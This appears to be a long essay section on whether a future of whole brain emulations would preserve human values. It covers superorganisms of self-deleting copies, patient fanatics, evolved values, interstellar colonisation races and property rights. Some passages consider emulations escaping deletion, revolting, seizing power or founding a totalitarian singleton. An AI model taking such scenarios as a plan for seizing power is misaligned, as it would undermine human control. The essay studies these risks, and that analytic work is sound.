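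Emulations would also undergo deliberate changes. In Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, an emulation replaces its own judgment with a rented module. The module is a perfect copy of somebody else's judgment, so an error check would confirm only that it arrived intact. In *Convergence and Compromise*, published by Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some people to upload and then modify themselves into any of a million different forms. They compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, but a slight difference in direction will put them far apart after a hundred miles.

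Some of these changes might be improvements. A contributor to the online discussion *value deathism* argues that any change in the values of future agents, sudden or gradual, makes the future worse by our values than it could have been. Another replies that this depends on whether "our" values are those of educated modern Westerners or a core common to every civilisation, such as the view that nobody should stab a person who has just saved their life. The reply matters for emulations because many people want to revise their opinions as they learn, and a system that froze their opinions would defeat that goal. However, comparing files cannot show whether they would welcome or dread a particular change.

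### Groups that restore themselves from a saved copy

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a way to keep goals nearly constant. His superorganisms are groups of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. The group saves one emulation and studies it exhaustively, with psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of its software. Once the group knows the emulation's loyalties, it makes as many copies as it needs. Each copy works for a limited time, then consents to deletion before experience can change its motives, and a fresh copy of the saved emulation replaces it.

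Shulman thinks competition would favour such groups even if nobody cared about stable goals. A group that doesn't mind deletion can use a fresh copy for every short task, as Alexander's hospital did with its surgeon. This might multiply output several times on jobs that take less than an hour. Workers who cared about their own survival would try to escape.

Training would widen the gap. A superorganism could give thousands or millions of copies different education or software changes, use the best performers as the template for the next round, and delete the rest. Some improvements would work only on the mind the group had experimented on, so other families could not use them. The group could also profit from its improvements without patent courts, because members with shared and stable aims could agree to limit their copying. If a family's improved members all copied themselves freely, they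 would soon drive their wages down to subsistence.

Shulman considers a market in which wages have already fallen to the cost of hardware. A family with even a modest advantage can then bid up the price of hardware until workers who live on their wages can no longer afford to run. He therefore expects superorganisms of some kind to make up most of the population in an unregulated market. A country that banned them could lose ground to one that didn't, and war might favour them too. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy an enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. This would be a disaster for people who care about their own survival, but a superorganism could rebuild its numbers with captured hardware and would regard the deaths as no worse than its routine deletions.

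Some people already hold attitudes that could lead a copy to accept deletion. A survey that Shulman cites asked philosophers whether a person survives if a machine destroys his body while building a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that he does, and slightly fewer thought that he dies. Others might accept deletion for the sake of a cause, as a soldier accepts death. Even an emulation who cared only about her own future selves would have a reason to found a superorganism. If she is about to become two people and cares equally about both, she will want each to care about the other as much as about itself, and she can use the same training methods to make sure that they do.

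Restoring a mind from a saved template brings back its earlier goals but erases what it has learned since. A group that wants to keep new knowledge has to save a new template from a mind that experience has already changed, and then check its goals again. If each new template keeps 99.9 per cent of some valued trait, and the tests cannot detect so small a loss, about 37 per cent of the trait remains after a thousand updates. The group could prevent this by comparing every template with the founder instead of the previous template, but the founder's knowledge of the world in which its copies had to act would become more and more out of date.

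Stability also preserves whatever goals the founder had. Like the digital enforcers described earlier, a superorganism could uphold a bad constitution as firmly as a good one, whether it won its position in the market or seized it. Shulman warns that this could lead to permanent totalitarianism. His paper concludes that superorganisms reduce the danger of unrestrained competition, because they make it easier to set up a singleton (a single decision-making power at the highest level), but increase the danger of a singleton with objectionable values.

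Superorganisms would compete before any singleton existed. If an alteration raised output but risked insanity or changed values, a group that refused it might fall below subsistence while its rivals expanded. Resetting keeps a group's members from accidentally drifting away from its aims, but the group may still have to choose between those aims and its survival. Shulman thinks humanity might do best to select, test and cultivate early emulations for benevolence. This is sensible, but such deliberate action would be unnecessary if a future of uploaded minds were guaranteed to keep something of value.

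### Whether stable minds would arrive in time

A reader of *Why might the future be good?* pointed out that Christiano had assumed a good deal about timing. People would have to build minds with stable goals before evolution had gone much further, and while people still had altruistic values to put into them. These minds would then have to beat competitors with less foresight, or at least survive alongside them.

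Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways in the short term, particularly during a transition to machine intelligence, and that he had not addressed this. He put the chance that people would handle it between 50 and 90 per cent, mainly because everyone wants the same outcome and nobody has yet seen an obstacle that is clearly too hard. The reader doubted that everyone wanted it, because many AI researchers seemed to prefer what the reader called "heuristic soup", designs made of useful habits without a stable goal behind them. Human brains arguably fit that description too, so a faithful emulation would start out short-sighted, which was the first of Christiano's historical problems, even though copying had solved the second.

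They also disagreed about how well minds with stable goals would compete. Christiano thought a competitor who cannot reason about the future seemed weak in the long run, and could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everybody else. The reader replied that the first minds with stable goals might be too inefficient to survive against other designs, even if one could survive as a singleton with no competitors.

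In an emulation economy, the more efficient design could win irreversibly without killing anyone. In the earlier example of 10,000 workers, a slightly cheaper rival pushed pay below everyone else's running costs, and workers without savings soon had to stop running. Even workers who foresaw this could do little about it unless they had capital to live on while they waited, so Christiano's argument is much stronger for emulations that own assets than for those that depend on wages.

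### Patient fanatics

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, at first accepts Christiano's claim that people who care about the distant future will gain the most influence over it, and asks what those people would want. He starts with aligned longtermists, who care about the distant future and have roughly the values Christiano would endorse, and shorttermists, who care little about it. His model uses the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − *f̄*), where *x* is a group's share of the population, *f* is the rate at which it spreads and *f̄* is the average rate. A group's share rises whenever it spreads faster than average.

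If these are the only two groups and the aligned longtermists always spread faster, their share of the population eventually approaches 100 per cent. If they start at 1 per cent and spread 50 per cent faster, they reach about 60 per cent after ten time steps. Growth is much slower with a 10 per cent advantage. Crawford reports that they grow from 1 per cent to 5 per cent within seven steps, but his equation implies that this takes about 17.

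He then adds fanatics, who care as much about the future as the aligned longtermists but want something terrible. The shorttermists spread at rate 1, the aligned longtermists at 1.5 and the fanatics at 1.8. At the start, there are a fifth as many fanatics as aligned longtermists. Solving the equation for these rates gives the following shares, in per cent.

| Time step | Aligned longtermists | Fanatics | Shorttermists |
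|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 98.8 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 81.0 |
| 10 | 17.6 | 70.7 | 11.7 |
| 15 | 5.2 | 94.5 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 98.8 | under 0.01 |

The aligned longtermists look successful for about the first eight steps, and their share peaks at just over 20 per cent before the fanatics overwhelm them.

Crawford concedes that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster than everyone else for ever, and he gives an example in which such groups fall behind. Ten fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2 and otherwise spread at 0.8, while the aligned longtermists keep to a steady 1.5. Some fanatical group is always growing faster than the longtermists, but each one averages only 0.92 over ten steps. The outcome therefore depends on long-run averages, which nobody knows how to estimate.

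One defence of Christiano's position is that impartial concern for others appeals to more people than fanaticism does. Crawford replies that fanatical movements have often spread fast in times of fear and upheaval. The defence is weaker still for emulations, because an emulation can spread its beliefs by copying itself, as fast as it can pay for hardware, even if it persuades nobody.

Crawford then questions the premise he had granted, that people who care about the future will shape it more than people who don't. Someone who takes the long term seriously has more reason to worry about unforeseen consequences and about whether her own values are right, so she may hesitate to do anything drastic. Others will take drastic action for short-term reasons. His example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement, which could have lasting effects whatever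 its motive. Christiano could answer that the effects of such decisions usually fade, while compound growth continues. That answer fails for irreversible decisions, and a society that lived through centuries in a few months could make many of those before compound growth gave patient people much influence.

Crawford concludes that nobody has a principled way to assign a probability to a good future. His examples show that selection for patience does not by itself select for anything good. They don't show that a good future is unlikely, and Christiano claimed only an expectation. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people who don't discount the future might come to dominate, since they save more and may have more children, but note that such people could be entirely selfish or follow a misguided ideology.

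### Descendants who want descendants

Christiano expects selection among patient minds not to depend on their final goals, but Hanson expects it to replace those goals. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he predicts that with enough further evolution our descendants will "directly and abstractly know that they simply value more descendants". He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

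Hanson starts from the fact that evolution favours creatures that behave as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants. Humans do this through a messy set of habits and desires that they poorly understand, and that work only in environments like those that shaped them. In varied and changing environments, a mind that understood its own goals could work out what to do in each new situation. Hanson thinks this applies to artificial minds as well as biological ones, and to teams that reproduce as a unit as well as individuals.

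He thinks laws and customs would not change the conclusion. If mobs punished anyone who broke their rules, selection would favour people who pleased the mob. If a democratic world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour people who gained influence over it. An altruist who builds a useful bridge helps civilisation now, but if the effort reduces the number of her descendants relative to others, fewer people in future will build bridges as she did.

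Christiano's altruist would reply that she, too, would put off building the bridge if building it reduced her influence. While competition lasts, she and Hanson's reproducer behave the same way, so selection favors neither. Their behavior differs once she starts using resources for happiness instead of growth. If competition ends because all resources have secure owners, she can turn hers into happy lives without falling behind. If it never ends, anything she devotes to happiness puts her behind rivals who still devote everything to growth, so she must either keep waiting or lose influence. Rivalry over distant stars could prolong the competition for a very long time. Even perfectly stable goals therefore protect value only if patient minds eventually reach a position where they can safely act on them.

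A reader of one of Hanson's later posts pointed out that the prediction leaves open what counts as a descendant. Nobody would be pleased to have a million children if they were mindless frogs, so anyone who values descendants must have some view about what counts as one. If an emulation recognised only minds with humour and affection as its descendants, its drive to reproduce would preserve both traits. Hanson's theory suggests that families with a looser definition would grow faster than its own wherever humour and affection hindered reproduction more than they helped it.

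In the 2021 post, Hanson sees only one escape, which is to stop evolution or slow it drastically. That would need a strong government over all of civilisation, would work only until that civilisation met expanding aliens, and would in his opinion risk a slow decay, so he thinks it is not worth doing. In a note added later the same day, he allowed that there might be many stable outcomes, and that in some of them maximising reproduction might also happen to maximise other things people value. Such an outcome could be hard to maintain, and could drift.

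In *More On Evolved Values*, Hanson partly changes his mind. He compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose stated values exist mainly to make a good impression and to show who one's allies are. Different coalitions need different values to unite around, so he now expects highly evolved descendants to profess a variety of ideals that are closer to ours than he had thought.

This is limited comfort if the ideals are only for show, because the decisions then still serve reproduction. Hanson adds that the more closely others can monitor someone's decisions, the less her professed values can differ from her real ones without exposing her as a hypocrite. Emulations would be easy to monitor, since an auditor could run a copy and watch it. Close monitoring might force them to live up to their ideals, but it might equally lead them to adopt ideals that require no sacrifice.

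Hanson has long been used to the idea that his distant descendants will be strange. Someone who shares that attitude could regard a universe of minds that want only more descendants as a success for our lineage. But if those minds were joyless, that universe would be a failure by nearly everyone's present values, even if the minds approved of themselves.

### What a patient minority could buy

Christiano suspects that altruists who survive and keep their goals would create most of the value in the future, even if they held only 1 per cent of resources. To do so, they would have to produce more than 99 times as much value per unit of resources as everyone else does on average.

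Christiano gives reasons for expecting a large ratio but no estimate, and describes his thinking here as mostly hand-waving. Self-interested people may arrange good lives for themselves, but they have little reason to create as many happy people as they could. Their resources might go to automation that experiences nothing, or to minds that crave survival but feel no joy. Christiano thinks only coordination, or a law of nature that productive people are happy, would rule this out, and he finds such a law implausible. If he is right about the automation, the ratio could be enormous. If Hanson is right that ordinary emulations would have lives worth living, it might be far below 99, and the altruists would matter less but the future would be better. So the claim is most plausible where the other 99 per cent of resources produce almost nothing of value. On a view that adds up value in proportion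 to resources, such a future would achieve about 1 per cent of the best possible, which is still immense in absolute terms.

Trade might raise that share. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a multi-millionaire who wants every known coin bearing Julius Caesar's portrait. He can buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because their owners would rather have his money. People with different moral views can make similar deals. If most people wanted only the common-sense utopia described earlier, they could have the Milky Way while a minority who wanted as much happiness as possible took every other reachable galaxy, and both groups would get nearly all they wanted. A few people who cared about the welfare of digital minds could also pay the rest to treat emulations well, if better treatment was cheap.

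Some trades would not require groups to divide resources. If one group valued only bliss and another mainly wisdom, they could agree to create beings with plenty of both.

The prospects for a bargain are much worse between groups that don't discount the future and always want more. If each group thinks a galaxy is best used in its own very particular way, neither has much to offer the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that similar views may be the hardest to reconcile. In their example, two sects that value worship but disagree about which god to worship cannot worship both at once, though either could bargain with an environmentalist.

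Selection for patience would make this problem worse. Impatient people will give up a great deal of their future resources for something they can enjoy soon, so trades with them are some of the best available. Patient altruists could grow rich through such trades, but so could patient fanatics, and the impatient would end up with little left to sell. Most resources would then belong to groups that want as much as possible for as long as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if one person in a thousand is an altruist of the right kind, such altruists might make up about one in a hundred of the people whose desires grow in proportion to resources. That is ten times their share of the population, but the other 99 in every hundred would be competing for the same galaxies.

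Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob hands over his resources. Stolen emulations would be especially easy to use as hostages, because a thief could copy them. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of what they own even if nobody carried out a threat. If people used even a small fraction of all resources to carry out threats, the harm could cancel most of the good on any view that gives bad things extra weight.

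Trade gives people a say in the outcome only if they control what they trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that evolutionary forces might determine the long-term future without any deliberate choice, even if nearly everyone shared the same moral view. Two families of emulations might both want to stop editing their members' minds, but each might continue because it could not be sure the other had stopped.

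## Whether the limits of space travel protect value

A patient emulation can safely enjoy its wealth only once the race for resources is over, and a race for the matter beyond the solar system could last billions of years. Hanson has argued that the competitors might use up much of the resources they were racing for. Shulman replied that the reachable part of the universe is too small for the race to put colonists with good aims at much of a disadvantage.

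### Hanson's wildfire

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998), colonists spread between oases, Hanson's term for places rich in resources, such as stars. A seed that lands at an oasis grows into a colony, which launches more seeds. Hanson assumes that whoever lands first at an empty oasis keeps it, because property rights seem especially hard to enforce against travellers moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. Every colony has the same technology, which no longer improves. The colonists have different goals and no common authority, and they have raced for so long that only the fastest strategies remain at the front.

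If each colony at the front launched a thousand seeds and ten founded new colonies, some colonists could launch earlier or aim further, lose more seeds on the way, and still multiply while pulling ahead. Their descendants would take over the front, and colonists who took greater risks would overtake them in turn, until losing any more seeds would make their numbers shrink. Hanson concludes that at a stable front, on average only one of the seeds launched from each oasis survives to colonise another.

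Colonists would also pay enormous sums for tougher seeds. If the danger is the same in every light-year and a colony must launch a trillion ordinary seeds for one to arrive, making the seeds tough enough to halve the danger would cut the number needed to a million, the square root of a trillion. Each tougher seed would therefore be worth a million ordinary ones.

Colonists who fell behind would still have the desires that had kept their ancestors at the front, so they would hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. Even in this model, the wave leaves a good deal of matter unused because that matter cannot support fast growth. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Slower colonists with different preferences might come later and use the leftover matter, but Hanson says he has not considered them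 much.

Bostrom cites this model when he argues that eudaemonic agents could not make up their losses for long by settling new territory, since more efficient rivals would eventually reach it first. Hanson's claim for such scenarios is modest. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), he gives at least a 5 per cent chance that a similar set of assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years.

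### What good aims would weigh

Shulman replied in 2012 with *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, a post on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can expand almost as fast as the Locusts until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then turn to welfare.

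In the meantime, the Eudaimonians' good aims would slow them down only by the weight of some extra instructions. A probe that can build more probes at its destination needs a capable AI, star maps and a technical library, which might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman supposes that an instruction to produce welfare eventually would add about one part in a billion to that storage. The probe's engines, factories and shielding could weigh far more than its memory, so he puts the loss of speed at one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind, or less than four light-days.

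In one of Shulman's examples, the civilisations start 10 light-years apart. If the Eudaimonians were slower by one part in a trillion, they would fall 10 light-years behind only after travelling 10 trillion light-years. Nobody could travel that far, because space is expanding at an accelerating rate. Even light that leaves Earth today will never reach sufficiently distant galaxies. Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) puts the limit at 16.5 billion light-years, measured by how far away the galaxies are now. Ten trillion light-years is about 600 times that distance. At Ord's limit, the Eudaimonians would be about six days behind.

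The reachable region shrinks as space expands. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years even neighbouring groups of galaxies will be out of reach of one another, so competition for new territory must eventually end. This limits how far selection can magnify a small handicap, as does the finite supply of atoms in an emulation economy.

Shulman's figure of one part in a trillion is a guess, and a much larger penalty would matter. If the instructions slowed the probe a thousand times as much, the Eudaimonians would be more than 16 light-years behind at the limit. They could save weight by sending most of the instructions later, since Shulman notes that a probe could obey orders sent after it by signal. A ship full of people living well during the voyage would add much more weight than the instructions. According to *What are the claims arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours*, an online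 summary of a paper by Armstrong and Sandberg, probes could reach 4.13 billion galaxies at 99 per cent of the speed of light but only 762 million at 80 per cent. Colonists who accepted that loss of speed for comfort would give up more than four-fifths of the galaxies.

The argument also depends on current cosmology. Shulman accepts that if unclaimed resources extended forever in all directions, any speed penalty would be too great, because the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones. Ord warns that accelerating expansion is not settled science, and *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) gives the same caution about its own scenario. Whether travel is limited depends on the ratio of pressure to energy density in dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration. The standard model sets this ratio at −1, but Heyl, in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, finds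 that the limit disappears if the ratio is −1/3 or higher. Even then, the Locusts would need at least 10 trillion years to gain 10 light-years, which is more than 700 times the present age of the universe.

### Short hops and long jumps

Shulman measures the handicap by distance, but selection in Hanson's model acts on each generation of colonies. If good aims slightly reduced the number of seeds a colony could send, the loss would compound at every stop, so the total loss would depend on the number of stops.

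Hanson's 2008 chapter assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage, but Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) that travel between galaxies would be relatively simple for a civilisation that already spans the stars. In *Space races* (2018), Sandberg points out that with such long jumps, selection has few generations in which to act. He suggests that probes might stop to gather fuel about every 100 million parsecs, or 326 million light-years.

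The table compares two types of colonist that start in equal numbers, one of which founds slightly fewer new colonies per generation. It shows how many colonies that type would have for every 100 of the other's by the time they reached Ord's limit.

| Length of hop | Generations | Handicap of 1 in a trillion | Handicap of 1 in a million | Handicap of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 1.65 billion | 99.8 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |
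| 1 million light-years | 16,500 | over 99.9 | 98.4 | effectively 0 |
| 326 million light-years | about 50 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 | 60 |

The number of generations in the top row is too high, because stars between galaxies are too sparse for jumps of ten light-years. A handicap as small as the one Shulman assumes would be harmless in every row. Colonists could keep using 1 per cent of their resources to live well along the way only if they travelled in very long jumps.

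Shulman expects even the Eudaimonians to burn some of the commons, matching the Locusts wherever extra fuel brought a noticeable gain in speed, since faster expansion would leave them with more to turn into good lives. But the gain would shrink as the universe filled up, and nobody would have a reason to burn the last systems settled. Sandberg's figures suggest that fuel would use only a small share of the available resources in any case. If engineers could convert mass perfectly into energy, the matter in one solar system would be enough to send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes at 96 per cent of the speed of light to each of the roughly 10²² stars within reach.

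Sandberg allows an exception for rivals whose probes already travel at the maximum possible speed. Each group could then improve its chances only by launching more probes, and it could use up any amount of matter doing so. This is close to the race Hanson describes.

### Knowing when to stop

Hanson largely agreed in a comment on Shulman's post. He wrote that a group that controlled a large fraction of the initial frontier could end up with a large fraction of the resources that nobody had burned. The group would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use an oasis for other purposes only once the oasis was too far behind the frontier to make much difference there. He added that this requires "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

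Shulman is right that a probe would not get bored, and error-checked copying would keep its instructions intact. But an emulation in charge of a probe could change its mind on the way, and even faithful software would need a rule for deciding that the race was over. Another commenter thought it bizarre to dictate a change of values to beings billions of years in the future, who would know their own wants better than we do. Orders sent after the launch could reflect what people had learned since, if the probe could tell them from a rival's forgeries.

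Hanson also pointed Shulman to his own work on colonists who stay behind. When a correspondent suggested in 1998 that squatters would follow the pioneers, Hanson replied that this sounded plausible but he hadn't modelled it. By 2008 he thought colonists could stay competitive while occasionally diverting a tiny fraction of resources at places far behind the front. A few settlers left at each oasis would be enough to make the burnt-out region "lively and full".

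According to the 2008 chapter, the type of colonist that fills a region depends on its share of the passing frontier, multiplied by the fraction of oases at which it leaves settlers. Suppose Eudaimonians make up only 1 per cent of the frontier but leave settlers at every oasis, while Locusts make up 99 per cent and leave settlers at one oasis in a thousand. The Eudaimonians would then end up with about 91 per cent of the settled region, though without the prime resources that the wave had already consumed. But Hanson gives no reason to expect the stragglers to be kind. He says that selection acts only weakly on who stays behind, so their character could be somewhat arbitrary.

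### Holding a settled system

The settlers would also need to keep what they had. A commenter on Shulman's post objected that if attackers could take settled systems, everyone might have to spend all their resources on attack and defence to survive. In the 2008 chapter, Hanson assumes that defenders have a natural advantage. Sending an invading seed across interstellar space takes a lot of resources, and even a moderately developed colony can meet it with far greater resources. Long-range weapons might destroy a colony using few resources, but they would not capture anything.

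Sandberg adds that settlers who can turn matter into energy could destroy their own resources rather than surrender them, so an invader would lose whatever it had spent on the attack. He notes that this deters only invaders who want resources. The threat is also less believable from Eudaimonians, because their star system would be full of the people they had come to create.

Fear of attack could cause a large loss of value even if no attack came. Shulman mentions a plan to use a system's energy slowly over trillions of years, because the same energy can support more computation once the universe is colder. Settlers who did not expect to hold their system that long could use up its energy quickly and still have good lives. But Sandberg says that using resources too early could lose a factor of 10³⁰, so their civilisation could flourish and still achieve almost none of what was possible.

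### Whether the probes would suffer

A commenter also asked whether a failed probe that ran out of energy might experience something like starvation. At the frontier Hanson describes, a trillion probes could fail for every new colony. Shulman answered that probes consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation, whereas a settled system could devote vast resources to happy minds. The commenter agreed that the settled minds would probably outweigh the probes if the settlers were creating beings for their own sake, and said he had been somewhat too pessimistic. An emulation could also travel as a stored file and experience nothing on the way.

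This reply works only where settlers create good lives. If Locust probes can suffer, a region they win could contain a great deal of pain and nothing good to offset it.

The commenter also feared that self-interested colonists would build private utopias that included victims, such as animals in simulated wilderness or characters in violent games. Shulman expected minds descended from humans to avoid this if kindness required little sacrifice. They might use software that acts out pain without feeling it, or fund extra happiness elsewhere, much as people now buy carbon offsets. The commenter was frustrated that most people he had talked to were indifferent to such suffering. Shulman's answer requires only a passionate minority with its own property, but that minority would have to be among the colonists.

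### Who would launch the probes

The commenter doubted that anyone would spend resources on happiness in distant galaxies when it would bring them nothing and simpler probes would be easier to build. Shulman replied that the first launches would require mobilising huge resources, and that few people would support a plan to create Locusts. Probes that built something useful could provide a buffer against aliens, send back scientific information and even return materials. He calculated that colonists within our galaxy could ship home the mass of Jupiter on slow orbits over millions of years by burning a moderate portion of it as fuel.

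Armstrong and Sandberg's work weakens the first part of that reply. They conclude that a civilisation spread across the stars could start colonising the whole reachable universe with modest amounts of energy and resources. Sandberg later described the resources needed as a small fraction of a solar system. One wealthy family of emulations might be able to pay for that without persuading anybody else.

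If first arrival settles ownership, small differences at launch could also decide the outcome. Suppose Locust and Eudaimonian probes leave the same place for the same distant galaxy, and chance events give each arrival time a standard deviation of one year. A probe that is six days slower still wins about 49.5 per cent of these races, but one that leaves ten years late wins fewer than one in a trillion. A civilisation that spent a decade debating its probes' instructions would therefore lose far more races because of the delay than because its probes carried the instructions.

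Sandberg finds that when two groups can see each other's plans, the one with more resources wins outright, because it can send equally heavy probes to the same places at higher speed. That would favour the Eudaimonians if they were richer. But a weaker group could still get there first by launching early and in secret, or by gathering fuel nearby before setting off for distant targets. In one of his examples, a rich group heads straight for a star 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. Its poorer rival would need 361 years going directly, but arrives in 214 by collecting resources first.

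A bad launch would be hard to correct. In a 1998 mailing-list exchange, Hanson estimated that the resources needed to catch colonists who get ahead of the colonization wave grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Sandberg warns of major waste if colonists lose contact with one another before anyone has set good ground rules.

Shulman's argument therefore protects good aims only if somebody already has them. If nobody with good aims launched any probes, it wouldn't matter that such aims would have delayed the launchers by only six days. If Eudaimonians launched half of the probes, on time, they could expect to hold nearly half of the reachable universe, which he says could be half as good as having it all. But an instruction to create misery would weigh no more than an instruction to create happiness, so patient fanatics could spread their aims just as easily.

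## Whether property, law and coordination would hold

The first emulations would start work in countries that already had courts, contracts and police, unlike settlers around a distant star, who would have to defend their territory themselves because no court could reach them. If those countries' institutions lasted, biological humans and music-loving emulations could keep what they owned, even if more productive minds far outgrew them.

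### The case for shared law

Hanson argues in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 Overcoming Bias post, that humans living among far more capable machines should mostly care whether the machines respect property. Most of his students wanted robots to be weak, short-lived and of low status, while most of the two dozen experts at a workshop thought it very important that robots have the right values. Hanson thinks both groups missed the main point. He compares humans in that future to someone choosing a country to retire to, who looks for agreeable company, low prices and protection against thieves without seeking out stupid or sickly neighbours or consulting surveys of their values.

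He expects machines to do so if they use the same law to keep the peace among themselves. Applied to emulations, the argument runs as follows:

1. Emulations would inherit human law, under which humans originally own everything.
2. They would depend on that law for contracts, loans and savings among themselves.
3. Seizing the property of humans, or of less competitive emulations, would endanger the law they depend on.
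4. So they would leave that property alone.

*The Age of Em* suggests that workers today don't rob retired people partly because that would threaten institutions everyone relies on, and partly because they have personal ties to retired people. No emulation expects to become a biological human, but the book adds that retired emulations would be similarly vulnerable. Hanson told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that an emulation's useful career might last a subjective century, after which it would have to retire to a slower speed. A rule that let productive minds rob unproductive ones would therefore put every working emulation at risk of being robbed after it retired.

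However, a government can rob one group and protect everyone else. The United States took land from Native American nations for generations while its courts upheld the settlers' titles to it. Emulations who wanted human property would need only a law that distinguished biological owners from software ones, which is an easy distinction to make. It would be harder to distinguish a retired emulation from one that takes time off for music, so the argument may be stronger for less competitive emulations than for humans.

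Caplan thinks human owners would have more power than Hanson allows. At Econlib (2016), he asks readers to suppose that foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's financial assets and housing. He argues that nobody would call them marginalised, because they would be fabulously rich and "ultimately in charge". But owners are in charge only while others carry out their instructions. If a firm's managers ran at a thousand times human speed, they would experience a thousand years between annual meetings with their human shareholders.

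Rapid growth would also make human property more tempting to seize. A reader of one of Hanson's posts suggested investing a small sum, such as $100, before the emulation economy takes off. If the investment kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, it would be worth about $1.7 billion after two years. Humans could live well on a tiny fraction of such gains, but anyone able to seize the rest would have a growing incentive to do so.

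The reviewer Steve Fuller objected that emulations might come to neglect humans as humans neglect other primates. In *Fuller on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that people identify more with their ancestors than with equally distant descendants. He compared this to a machine that transports people by copying them. Only about half of those who imagine entering it think the person who comes out would be them, but nearly everyone who imagines coming out thinks they were the person who went in. Emulations might therefore feel closer to humans than humans feel to them. Hanson accepts that emulations could still come to see humans more as we see animals, given enough change.

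The argument also requires emulations to have rights worth keeping, and Caplan doubts that they would. Hanson's students gave Caplan's view some support when they told Hanson that he should lose all human privileges if he became a robot. An enslaved emulation would have no savings or contracts to lose if the courts collapsed. Hanson notes that very unhappy immigrants might revolt, and that large numbers of them could vote to overturn the law. Emulations would likewise have a reason to revolt if they had no rights, and could outvote humans if they had full rights.

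### Whether anyone could own computing time

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would protect eudaemonic agents. The first is that property rights are imperfectly enforced. Rivals might rob eudaemonic agents in a coup or through many minor assaults, or persuade governments to pass unfair laws. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but he expects the more productive side to gain on balance.

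Emulations would be unusually vulnerable to theft because they would depend on processor time as humans depend on food, shelter and a body. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the danger depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce property rights in processor time, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if processor time were easy to steal. A government that captured its neighbour's computers could fill them with copies of its own soldiers and engineers.

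Computer security also determines whether developers should publish their work. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness would make emulation safer if the computers running it can be kept secure, but may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. Publication would presumably let many groups build emulations at about the same time, so none would gain a long lead, but it would also help anyone who wanted to run them on stolen machines. Eckersley and Sandberg cite some arguments that security is achievable, and tentatively recommend open science and free software.

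They also think that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. Suppose the first emulation costs $1 million a year to run, a human worker costs $50,000, and the price of computing halves every two years. Society then has more than eight years to adapt before emulations undercut that worker. If the same breakthrough came twenty years later, the first emulation would cost about $1,000 a year and could compete for jobs immediately.

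The order of discoveries may also matter, though Eckersley and Sandberg are less confident about this. They suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would be more emulations at the start, which might make it harder for one person's copies to seize power. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?* treats scanning a brain and modelling how its parts work as largely independent problems, both of which developers must solve. If modelling came last, developers might already have many scans and fast computers to run them on. The larger number of emulations might then reduce the risk of a seizure of power, but their sudden arrival might increase another risk.

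### Honest courts and changing owners

Even if property rights were perfectly enforced, Bostrom's second doubt would remain: owners' values may change. Eudaemonic agents could gradually lose interest in the activities that made them eudaemonic while keeping all their property, and courts would have no reason to intervene. To prevent this, the agents would have to live for ever with unchanged tastes or pass those tastes on undiluted, or else at least as many agents would have to acquire such tastes as lost them. If 1 per cent of eudaemonic owners lost their tastes in each generation and nobody acquired them, the group would shrink to about 5 per cent of its original size after 300 generations.

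Bostrom suggests a private remedy called a safety pact. Before altering itself, an emulation would give agents it trusted the power to undo the alteration if they believed its earlier self would not have approved. It could even appoint an unaltered copy of itself, which would know exactly what the emulation had cared about. But somebody would have to enforce the pact against an altered mind that now preferred to stay altered, and emulations that skipped the review could adopt profitable changes sooner.

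Bostrom's third doubt is about paying for the survival of eudaemonic life. If a million people want such life to exist in the distant future, each can enjoy that prospect whether or not they contribute. Economists call such a benefit a public good. People who value it may therefore not pay for it themselves, even though they buy their own holidays without a subsidy.

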